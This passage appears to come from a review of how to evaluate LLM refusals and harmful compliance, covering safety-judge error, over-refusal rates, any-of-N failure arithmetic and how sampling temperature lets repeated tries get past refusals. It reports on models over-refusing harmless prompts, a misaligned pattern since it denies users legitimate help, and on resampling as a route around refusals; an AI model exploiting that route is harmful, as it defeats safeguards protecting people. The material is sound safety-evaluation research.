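*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment. The study put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both plainly and with four kinds of attack. People then rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless by the human ratings, four published safety judges did little better than chance. For answers to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

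Those figures come from an unusually hard set of answers. One judge had already flagged all of them, which excluded the obvious refusals that almost any judge labels correctly. Accuracy over a whole test would be much higher, but an ASR counts only flagged answers, so errors among them matter most.

Panels of judges help less than one might expect. The researchers found requests on which the four judges agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. Howard and colleagues use the majority label of three safety classifiers, which guards against an error by one classifier but not an error all three share. In *ShallowDefend*, agreement between every pair of judges was above chance but only moderate, and judges of the same type also differed.

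Other checks have been more reassuring. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people labelled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labelled 150 unsafe. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 also gave similar totals over about 3,150 answers in ten languages. Similar totals don't show that judges agree on individual answers, though, since a judge that wrongly flags 20 safe answers and misses 20 unsafe ones still gets the total right. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared labels answer by answer and found that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many harmless answers as unsafe. GPT-4.1-mini did so less often but agreed less with people overall.

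A tester can correct for false alarms by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. For example, suppose a judge flags answers to 60 of 500 requests, an ASR of 12%. People read 50 of those answers and confirm 30, so precision is 60% and the corrected ASR is 7.2%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this correction moved an attack that samples up to 10,000 variations of each request from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction can only lower a score, so people also have to read some of the answers the judge didn't flag to find harmful ones it missed.

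A language-model judge can label identical answers differently. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), Qwen2.5-7B produced five identical answers to each of 154 prompts under greedy decoding. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, gave mixed labels to the identical answers for nine of those prompts. Setting the judge's temperature to zero and labelling each distinct answer only once would remove most of this noise.

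### Refusals are easier to label than harm

How much the choice of judge affects the results depends on the question the judge answers. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated parts of harmful requests into Chinese or Spanish and had each answer judged separately on whether it refused and whether it gave operationally useful content (unsafe compliance). In a pilot with 2,376 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, two judges from different companies agreed on refusal 97.9% of the time, but replacing one with the other raised the measured unsafe-compliance rate from 6.4% to 17.4%.

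The disagreements explain how both can be true. On refusal, the judges differed on 49 answers, 25 in one direction and 24 in the other, so the errors nearly cancelled out. On unsafe compliance, the second judge flagged 147 of the first judge's 152 cases and 266 that the first judge had not flagged, because it applied a lower threshold for what counts as useful detail.

The choice of judge affected the differences between conditions much less than the rates themselves. In the pilot, translating the harmful part of the request raised unsafe compliance by 11.5 points under one judge and 9.9 under the other. In the main experiment, the judges agreed much more closely on unsafe compliance than in the pilot, and switching judges changed the main differences by at most 1.1 points for the two models in the primary analysis.

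Zhou and colleagues also had two people label 185 answers from the main experiment. Each judge matched the final human label on refusal for at least 182 answers, and on unsafe compliance for at least 177, or about 96%. But only 15 of the 185 answers were unsafe, so agreement on unsafe compliance could be high even if many flags were wrong. The first judge flagged 20 answers as unsafe and the second flagged 21. People confirmed 14 in each case, so about three in ten flags were wrong.

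When harmful answers are very rare, raw agreement between judges is almost uninformative. On 2,691 answers from GPT-5.4-mini, one judge found 5 unsafe answers and the other found 19, with only one in common. They still agreed on 99.2% of all answers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.081, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

It is tempting to conclude that a tester can ignore judge error when comparing two settings and looking only at the difference. That works if the judge makes the same errors under both settings, and a change of prompt style may break that condition. If a share $\alpha$ of answers is truly harmful, the share that the judge flags is

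$$P(\text{flag}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose, as an invented case, that 5% of answers are harmful under both a cautious and a creative system prompt, and the judge catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 1% of the plain answers that the cautious prompt produces, but 4% of the creative prompt's dramatic ones. The measured rates are then 5.5% and 8.3%, a gap of nearly three points that comes entirely from the judge. Human checks should therefore cover a sample from each setting and estimate the error rates separately.

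### Why both kinds of error need reporting

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) under greedy decoding, measuring over-refusal on harmless prompts and harmful compliance on toxic ones. Two judges gave over-refusal rates that correlated at 0.990, but their harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One author then reviewed 50 disagreements and reported siding with one judge 47 times and with the other 41 times. The review is hard to interpret because these counts total 88, when they could total at most 50 if the judges gave different labels in every case.

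Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated on OR-Bench ($r = -0.032$, $p = 0.89$). Four models show the range:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The near-zero correlation depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that did badly on both measures. Across the other 20 models, the published OR-Bench rates have a correlation of about −0.40, so models that refused harmless prompts more often tended to give fewer harmful answers. That fits better with Cui and colleagues' finding that models which refuse toxic prompts more often also refuse harmless ones more often. "Uncorrelated" is probably too strong, but a correlation of −0.40 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

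Reporting only refusals of harmful prompts would therefore make Airavata look better than it is, and reporting only over-refusal would do the same for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both unsafe answers and over-refusal, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless prompts. The correlation is across different models, so it doesn't predict what happens when a deployer changes one model's system prompt. Making a model more cautious may well raise both kinds of refusal, and the only way to find out is to measure both before and after the change.

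### The chance of at least one failure

A user who dislikes an answer can ask again, so the failure rate per answer is not the whole risk. Let $p$ be the probability that one sampled answer to a prompt fails, meaning here that it is harmful. The probability that it doesn't fail is $1-p$. If $N$ answers are independent, the probability that none of them fails is $(1-p)^N$, and the probability that at least one fails is

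$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $N = 10$, this is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. The formula is correct for a single prompt at a fixed setting, because separate random draws are independent. Using a whole test set's average failure rate as $p$ is a mistake, because failure rates differ between prompts. The correct any-of-$N$ failure rate is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^N$ over the prompts, where $p_i$ is the failure rate of prompt $i$.

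The four cases below are invented. Each has 500 prompts and an average failure rate of exactly 2%.

| How the risk is spread | Prompts with at least one failure in 10 answers |
|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 18.3% |
| 50 prompts fail 20% of the time, the rest never | 8.9% |
| 20 prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 4.0% |
| 10 prompts always fail, the rest never | 2.0% |

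The formula gives the right answer only in the first row. Extra tries add less for a prompt that already fails often, so concentrating the same total risk in fewer prompts lowers the any-of-$N$ rate. This is because $1-(1-p)^N$ is concave in $p$, and the average of a concave function is never greater than its value at the average.

Compliance is concentrated in a small share of request-model pairs. Larsen collected 20 answers to each of 876 harmful requests from each of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. The published shares imply that about 6% of all answers complied. If every pair had that same risk, about 71% of the 3,504 pairs would have produced at least one compliant answer in 20, but only 454 (13%) did. The five answers at temperature 0 were near-repeats, which explains some of the gap, but even 15 independent answers would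 have given about 60%.

The risk was high for those 454 combinations, where Larsen expected a median of two tries before the first compliant answer. Copyright requests were the least stable, and 89.3% of them changed label often across the 20 answers, but many deployers would worry less about copyright than about weapons. A single any-of-$N$ figure doesn't show these differences between topics, so it helps to list the prompts that fail repeatedly and their topics.

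The safest way to measure the any-of-$N$ rate is to draw $N$ answers to each prompt and count directly. This rate can differ greatly from a per-answer rate. At a temperature of 2, Howard and colleagues found that a single draw preserved 91.9% of greedy refusals on average, but 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, gave at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws.

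### Designing the comparison

A deployer might want to compare a cautious system prompt with a creative one while also considering a higher temperature. If the cautious prompt runs at temperature 0.3 and the creative one at 1.0, the results can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the temperature. The test should run each prompt at each temperature, which also shows whether the two changes reinforce each other. The creative prompt might lower the refusal rate by 2 percentage points at the low temperature and 9 at the high one, and a test at only one temperature would miss that difference.

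Every combination, or cell, should use the same harmful and harmless prompts, model version, chat template, truncation settings and length limit. A low length limit could make a creative prompt that produces longer answers look safer by cutting them off before the harmful part. When Zhou and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, the cap cut off 10.0% of them, and the share differed between conditions by up to 6.8 percentage points. At 4,096 tokens, it cut off 0.8%.

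Missing answers also need a rule. Zhou and colleagues treated ten empty answers as missing, because scoring them as non-refusals would have inflated their main differences by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Dropping a prompt from every cell when one cell fails keeps the comparison balanced, but it can change what the test covers. Zhou and colleagues required each request to pass quality checks in all nine conditions, which helped cut 300 harmful requests to 190, and none of the 45 copyright requests remained.

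Each cell that uses sampling needs several answers per prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen compared the label of a single answer with the majority label of five. The two matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, the majority label of three answers matched the majority label of five 94.8% of the time. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same five answers. Three answers may be enough to show what a model usually does, but they can still miss a rare harmful answer, and measuring an any-of-ten rate takes ten.

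More answers per prompt don't replace more prompts. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the average failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{mean}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}{k}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as $k$ grows, but the first, which reflects differences between prompts, does not. Suppose 50 of 500 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. The standard error of the average is about 0.97 percentage points with one answer per prompt and 0.71 with ten. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would give 0.31, less than half the correct value.

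A bootstrap by prompt avoids that error by keeping answers to the same prompt together. The analyst draws 500 prompts at random with replacement from the original 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes the answers from every cell each time a prompt is drawn. The analyst then recalculates the difference between settings and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting differences is the interval.

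A full report for each cell has five measures.

| Measure | Prompts | How to score it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-set refusal rate | Harmful | Classifier or language model, with a human check | Some non-refusals are harmless |
| Harmless-set refusal rate | Harmless, matched in style | The same judge | Some of the prompts may deserve refusal |
| Harmful answers, per answer and any-of-$N$ | Harmful | Two judges, with people reading a sample from each cell | Judge thresholds and accumulated false alarms |
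| Coherence | Both | A separate label, applied before the others | Incoherent text can pass for refusal or for compliance |
| Output diversity | Harmless | A stated measure, on coherent answers that don't refuse | Near-identical refusals lower it, and nonsense raises it |

The design needs 42,000 answers, because each of the 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts is written in two styles, and each version gets one greedy answer and ten answers at each of two higher temperatures. It also produces so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. The deployer should choose, before seeing any results, the one or two comparisons that will determine the decision, and correct the rest for multiple testing. In Zhou and colleagues' primary analysis, three of four main differences were about 5.3 points, with intervals that excluded zero, yet none stayed significant after such a correction.

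### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester runs 500 harmful prompts once under a cautious system prompt and once under a creative one, at the same temperature. The model refuses 470 (94%) under the cautious prompt and 445 (89%) under the creative one.

| | Refused under creative | Not refused under creative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused under cautious | 430 | 40 | 470 |
| Not refused under cautious | 15 | 15 | 30 |
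| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

Only the 55 prompts that changed label carry information about the difference. Forty lost their refusal under the creative prompt and 15 gained one, so the paired difference is $(15-40)/500$, or −5.0 points. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sqrt{(40+15) - \frac{(40-15)^2}{500}} = \frac{\sqrt{53.75}}{500} \approx 0.0147$$

or 1.47 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 2.9 points either side, and a 95% interval from about −7.9 to −2.1. A bootstrap by prompt would give nearly the same result. If the two settings made no difference, a prompt that changed label would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in a thousand tests.

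If the tester had ignored the pairing and compared 470 of 500 with 445 of 500 as if they came from different prompts, the interval would have run from −8.4 to −1.6. Pairing narrows the interval only modestly here because a fair number of prompts changed in each direction. It would narrow it more if nearly all the changes went one way.

With several answers per prompt, the tester replaces each prompt's single yes or no with the share of its answers that are refusals, then resamples prompts as before. The interval accounts for the choice of these 500 prompts from a larger pool of similar ones, but not for judge error or the wording of the two system prompts. Another creative system prompt might lower the refusal rate by 1 point or by 12, so a claim about creative prompts in general requires testing several system prompts of each kind.

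The tester also doesn't know how many of the non-refusals were harmful. There are 30 under the cautious prompt and 55 under the creative one, few enough for two people to read them all without knowing which setting produced each one. If they find 10 harmful answers among the 30 and 12 among the 55, the rate of harmful answers has gone from 2.0% to 2.4%, and most of the lost refusals became harmless replies. If they find 10 and 35, the rate has risen to 7.0%, even though the refusal rates are the same in both cases.

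## Setting the temperature: what more random sampling does to refusals

Two tests found refusal rates almost unchanged when the temperature was raised to as high as 1.0, while a larger study at temperatures up to 2.0 found that models refused noticeably less often. These results are compatible because the experiments covered different temperatures, averaged over different prompts and allowed different numbers of tries.

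### Temperatures up to 1.0

For SORRY-Bench's main results, Xie and colleagues sampled one answer per request at a temperature of 0.7, which they considered close to how people use commercial chat services. TrustLLM's makers used 1.0 to get more varied answers, while MLCommons, an industry consortium, used 0.01 to make its results repeatable. Xie and colleagues knew of earlier research in which changing only the decoding settings noticeably raised the rate of harmful answers from open models.

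To check whether their choice mattered, they ran six open models on the same 440 requests with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model fulfilled.

| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% | 23% |
| Llama-3-70B | 35% | 36% |
| Gemma-7B | 18% | 21% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32% | 37% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 67% | 65% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 68% | 65% |

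Xie and colleagues concluded that the choice between greedy decoding and sampling had no significant effect. Four of the six models were slightly more compliant under greedy decoding, the opposite of what we would expect if randomness weakened refusals. The largest gap was Vicuna's, at five points, or about 22 requests. In a separate comparison, they give Vicuna's ordinary rate as 35% instead of 32%, so a gap of a few points may just reflect variation between runs. They also sampled 26 open models three times each at temperature 0.7 and found little variation in the overall rates.

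These checks support using a temperature of 0.7 to rank models, which is what Xie and colleagues needed. They did not test a range of temperatures, though they say an ideal evaluation would.

Cui and colleagues did test a range, but for over-refusal. They ran two models that refuse many harmless requests on OR-Bench Hard-1K.

| Temperature | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | 87.4% |
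| 0.25 | 96.7% | 86.6% |
| 0.5 | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 0.75 | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| 1.0 | 95.5% | 85.5% |

The refusal rate fell by 0.7 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 1.9 points for Llama-2-7B between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1.0. Deployers can't expect a modest rise in temperature to fix over-refusal in models like these. The test is weaker evidence about models that refuse harmless prompts only some of the time, because a model that refuses 96% of a prompt set probably gives refusal a very high probability on most of those prompts. Cui and colleagues advise anyone who plans to use an uncommon temperature to test the model at that temperature.

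### Stable averages, unstable answers

The overall refusal rate can stay the same while individual answers change. If more random sampling turns 20 refusals into compliant answers and 20 compliant answers into refusals, the rate doesn't change.

Larsen observed this at temperatures up to 1.0. For each model and temperature, he counted the harmful requests whose five answers did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance).

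| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

Label changes became more common for every model between temperatures 0 and 1.0, and more than quadrupled for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet compliance did not rise steadily with temperature, and was lowest (3.0%) at 1.0. Larsen speculates that more random answers may have been less coherent and so less likely to count as compliance. This fits poorly with a later finding on one of the same models by Howard and colleagues, that only 0.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to harmful prompts at 1.0 were degenerate or impossible to label, although they may have used different truncation settings.

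The figures at a temperature of 0 aren't zero, partly because the judge's labels vary and partly because greedy decoding isn't perfectly repeatable. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran the same greedy test and found that only 12% to 58% of answers were identical, depending on the run, because the software grouped requests differently and tiny numerical differences changed a word. The refusal label changed for 1.0% to 4.3% of the cells, though the changes nearly cancelled out. A single greedy run is therefore a slightly noisy baseline, and a difference of a point or two on individual prompts may have nothing to do with temperature.

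### Following refusals up to 2.0

Howard and colleagues asked what happens to the particular refusals a model gives under greedy decoding. They measured ordinary sampling as a baseline for a decoding method that protects those refusals. They tested seven open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B) on 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench (200), XSTest (450) and WildJailbreak (2,000). A little over half of the prompts were harmless.

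The procedure had three steps:

1. Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding. The panel of three safety classifiers decided which answers were refusals. Depending on the model, this gave between 1,107 and 1,313 refused prompts.
2. Each model then answered with ordinary sampling, ten times at each of three temperatures (1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), with a limit of 128 tokens per answer.
3. The researchers sorted each sampled answer to a refused prompt into three groups: coherent refusals, coherent non-refusals, and answers that were degenerate or impossible to label. Only the coherent refusals counted as preserved.

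At a temperature of 2.0, a sampled answer was still a refusal for an average of 91.9% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding, with results for individual models and prompt sets ranging from 83.98% to 97.87%. The average, calculated from the published results, was 96.8% at 1.0 and 95.1% at 1.5.

Sampling several answers to the same prompt considerably raises the risk that at least one is not a refusal. The next table gives the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten sampled answers was a coherent non-refusal.

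| Model | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Even at a temperature of 1.0, ten tries got past the refusal on about one prompt in six for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-4-E4B. Similarly, when Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat at 0.8, they found no harmful output with one answer per request but a good deal with 100. A low temperature reduces the risk from repeated tries but doesn't remove it.

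The risk is again concentrated in some prompts. At temperature 2.0, 6.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers to refused harmful prompts were coherent non-refusals. If every prompt had carried that same risk, about 47% of the refused prompts would have produced at least one such answer in ten tries, but Howard and colleagues observed 25.1%.

The table doesn't reliably show which model is safest, because each model ran with its own truncation settings. Llama-3.1-8B ran with p-less sampling, a newer truncation method, instead of its default settings, so its figures don't apply to a service that uses those defaults.

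Results also varied considerably between runs. For Gemma-4-E4B on WildJailbreak at temperature 2.0, the standard deviation across the ten runs was 5.1 points. Independent draws for the 967 refused prompts would have given about 1 point, so answers within a run were correlated. Using the same random seed for every prompt in a run could explain this, although Howard and colleagues don't discuss the cause. A tester who samples each prompt once, with one seed, could be off by several points.

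### Lost refusals and gained refusals

Preservation covers only the prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so it counts only lost refusals. Sampling can also produce a refusal where greedy decoding produced an answer, so a fall of 8% in preserved refusals doesn't mean that the refusal rate falls by 8 points.

In Howard and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of 1,300 harmful prompts (78.4%) under greedy decoding. Based on their figures, an average run at temperature 2.0 lost about 76 of those refusals but refused about 41 of the other 281 prompts. The refusal rate therefore fell by less than 3 points, to about 75.7%.

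Averaged across the seven models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts also fell at temperature 2.0, by 2.4 points on JailbreakBench, 2.8 on XSTest and 3.7 on WildJailbreak. The change varied widely. Gemma-4-E2B's refusal rate rose by 1.6 points on XSTest's harmful prompts, while Qwen3.8-27B's fell by 9.6 points on WildJailbreak's.

Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 can have almost no net effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, Howard and colleagues also report the share of all prompts that the model handled as the dataset expects, by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. At 1.0, that share was within 0.2 percentage points of its value under greedy decoding on all three prompt sets. By 2.0, it had fallen by 1.5 to 4.1 points. The small change at 1.0 agrees well with what Xie and colleagues and Cui and colleagues found at or below that temperature.

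Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the measures are separated. At temperatures up to 1.0, the overall refusal rate stays roughly level because about as many responses change from refusals to answers as from answers to refusals. A user who can ask again still benefits from the changes to answers, and a later refusal does not take away an answer they already have.

Some lost refusals are improvements, because between 8% and 17% of the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding were harmless. But high temperatures don't reliably reduce over-refusal. At a temperature of 2.0, Gemma-4-E4B's answer rate on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts was 5.6 percentage points higher than under greedy decoding, while Qwen3.8-27B's answer rate on XSTest's harmless prompts was 11.6 points lower. Incoherent text made up at most 7.2% of answers in any of these tests, which is too little to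 explain the whole drop, so Qwen3.8-27B must also have refused more harmless questions.

Some other losses may come from labelling. Three of the researchers checked 50 answers by hand, and their majority vote matched the panel's label on all 25 non-refusals but on only 20 of the 25 refusals. If the greedy runs had a similar share of doubtful refusals, some of the prompts counted as losing a refusal never clearly had one. Such borderline answers are also the most likely to change label when the wording shifts.

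### Three prompt sets and no jailbreaks

The average share of greedy refusals preserved varied only slightly between prompt sets. The averages are unweighted and use the seven models' published results.

| Prompt set | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 97.8% | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| XSTest | 96.7% | 94.9% | 92.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 96.0% | 94.2% | 90.6% |

The order is the same at all three temperatures, but it doesn't hold for every model. At temperature 2.0, the preservation rate was lowest on WildJailbreak for four models, on XSTest for two and on JailbreakBench for one. The gap between JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak was widest for Gemma-4-E4B, which preserved 90.4% of its refusals on the first and 86.3% on the second.

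The prompts' wording may explain part of the difference. Larsen found that requests with plainly alarming words were somewhat more stable across his 20 answers, and requests of several sentences somewhat less so. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21), and he presents them as ideas to test. Topic mattered more, and his 15 self-harm requests hardly ever changed label.

The experiment included no prompts written to get around a refusal. Howard and colleagues used only WildJailbreak's direct requests, harmful and harmless, which contain no jailbreak tactics. The prompts from JailbreakBench and XSTest are plain requests too. The WildJailbreak row is therefore not a result about in-the-wild jailbreaks.

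This evidence therefore leaves open how sampling affects jailbreak prompts. Sampling might undo more refusals on these prompts, because a prompt designed to weaken a refusal should leave the model less certain about refusing, and a less certain refusal is easier to undo. But the preservation calculation would exclude jailbreak prompts that already work under greedy decoding, since there is no refusal to preserve. A deployer worried about jailbreaks would need to run collected jailbreak prompts at the intended temperature and report the overall rate of harmful answers as well as preservation.

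### How a sampled answer leaves a refusal

Howard and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-7B's internal states to find out why sampling changes some refusals but leaves most intact. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and their 100 harmless counterparts.

The linear classifier that reads a model's state at the last token of the prompt separated refusals from non-refusals with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996 across the seven models. (An AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen non-refusal, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers also tracked when the word "sorry" emerges in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next word. In the 17 refusals they followed, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23.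 They caution that this shows where the word appears but does not identify where the model decides.

Sampling changes the wording of the model's answers. The researchers took the 91 harmful prompts that the model refused with a stock opening under greedy decoding and drew eight answers to each at temperature 2.0. In 57% of cases, the first four tokens matched the greedy answer. In 24%, the answer no longer began with any known refusal phrase, and in 19% it began with a different one.

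Answers that changed their opening usually still refused. At temperature 2.0, about 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals on JailbreakBench remained refusals. Since 43% of answers changed their opening, this suggests that roughly five in six of those still refused. If refusal depended entirely on the first few words, many more of them should have complied. The state that the classifier reads is still there after an unusual first word, and it probably keeps steering the answer towards a refusal.

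The changes in wording are large. This table covers Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers to the harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding, in all three prompt sets.

| Temperature | Refusal with a stock opening | Refusal with a softer phrase, such as "I'm here to" | Acknowledgement, then refusal | Other refusal, recognised only by the judges | Coherent non-refusal | Degenerate or impossible to label |
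|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 72.5% | 12.9% | 3.7% | 6.5% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 61.7% | 19.0% | 4.0% | 9.2% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 47.3% | 23.1% | 3.6% | 18.5% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, stock openings fell by 25 points, while refusals of all kinds fell by about 3. A tester who counted refusals by matching stock openings would therefore greatly overstate the loss of safety.

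Howard and colleagues also found signs that refusal weakens inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into many features with only a few active at once, to identify two features associated with refusing. As the temperature rose from 1.0 to 2.0, the share of the first four answer tokens on which the features were active fell from 32.7% to 28.9% for one and from 48.7% to 41.4% for the other. Comparable features unrelated to refusal barely changed.

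The drop came from answers that didn't begin with the greedy opening. In answers that began with a different known refusal phrase, the feature in the later layer was active at 26.3% of those tokens, compared with 56.1% in answers that repeated the greedy opening. This could mean that a change of wording weakens the model's internal tendency to refuse, making compliance more likely. Or the feature may simply respond to the stock phrase itself, as the researchers' automatic description of it suggests ("safety framing or refusal-style wording"). The experiment covers one model and doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

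### When a harmless answer turns harmful

Sampling could also turn a harmless answer into a harmful one on prompts that the model doesn't refuse. Howard and colleagues took the prompts that each model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding and sampled answers to them at temperature 2.0. The share of harmful answers ranged from 0.72% for Qwen3.5-9B to 1.40% for Llama-3.1-8B.

These rates are per answer. If a user drew ten answers to each prompt, at most about 7% to 13% of prompts would produce at least one harmful answer, and fewer would if the harmful answers clustered on a few prompts, as lost refusals do. The judges may also have mislabeled some harmless answers as harmful, since a rate near 1% is close to the error rate one might expect from any automatic judge.

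The figures don't cover the prompts that lost a refusal, where the danger is greater. Some indication comes from 31 unusual cases in which a greedy answer began by offering help and then declined. Sampled at temperature 2.0, these prompts produced 310 answers, of which 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful, so most answers that didn't refuse were not harmful. The group is too small and unusual to generalise from, but the any-of-ten figures above count non-refusals, and the rate of harmful answers is probably lower.

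### Where each finding applies

The experiments mostly cover small and medium-sized open models answering plain requests. Howard and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the five models that offered it, so their figures may not apply to models that reason before answering. Some services don't let the deployer choose a temperature. For example, it was fixed at 1.0 when Xie and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. None of these experiments varied the system prompt and the temperature together, so they can't show whether a creative persona makes the losses worse.

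| Finding | Temperature | Prompts and models | Answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall compliance with harmful requests changes by 5 points or less | Greedy against 0.7 | 440 harmful requests, six models | One |
| Over-refusal changes by less than 2 points | 0 to 1.0 | About 1,000 harmless prompts, two models that refuse most of them | One |
| Labels change more often between answers | 0 to 1.0 | 876 harmful requests, four models | Five at each temperature |
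| A sampled answer preserves about 97%, 95% and 92% of greedy refusals | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | Only prompts refused under greedy decoding, seven models | One, averaged over ten runs |
| 3–17%, 6–26% and 15–38% of refused prompts yield a coherent non-refusal | 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | The same prompts and models | Ten |
| 0.7–1.4% of answers turn harmful | 2.0 | Only prompts answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, seven models | One, averaged over ten runs |

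For a deployer who shows each user one answer at a temperature of 1.0 or below, the first two rows are the most relevant, and the choice of temperature probably matters less than the choice of model. Where users can regenerate answers freely, the any-of-ten row is a better guide, and it gives reason for caution even at 1.0. Above 1.0, both the single-answer and repeated-answer risks grow, but by amounts that differ so much between models that a deployer can measure them only by testing the chosen model with its own truncation settings.

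## Asking for varied answers in the prompt, and other ways to raise diversity

Raising the temperature is the usual way to get more varied answers, but it only spreads out the probabilities a model already has, and instruction tuning makes those very uneven. A deployer can often get more variety at an ordinary temperature by changing the prompt or by letting an untuned model write part of the answer. Researchers have measured the effect of these methods on diversity in some detail, but have studied their effect on refusals much less.

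### Why tuning narrows the output

Zhang and colleagues measured how output diversity fell during the training of Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They had each copy continue poems and scored the semantic diversity of the results. The base model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored 45.4%. When asked plainly for one continuation ("direct prompting"), the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference optimisation.

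Zhang and colleagues blame the people who rate answers for preference optimisation. In HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers, they found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same score for correctness. Raters tended to find the answer that a base model considered more probable more helpful. Suppose that raters reward familiar text with strength $\alpha$, and that training penalises drift from the base model with strength $\beta$. Among equally good answers $y$, the tuned model's probabilities are then

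$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Any positive value makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, so tuning makes common answers more common. For example, if $\gamma$ were 5 and the base model produced one of two equally funny jokes twice as often as the other, the tuned model would produce it 32 times as often as the other.

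Sampling at a temperature of 5 would not reverse this sharpening, even though a temperature of 0.2 also raises odds to the power of 5. The sharpening acts on whole answers, while temperature acts on every token, including the many places where only one word makes sense. The text would become incoherent well before the two jokes became equally likely.

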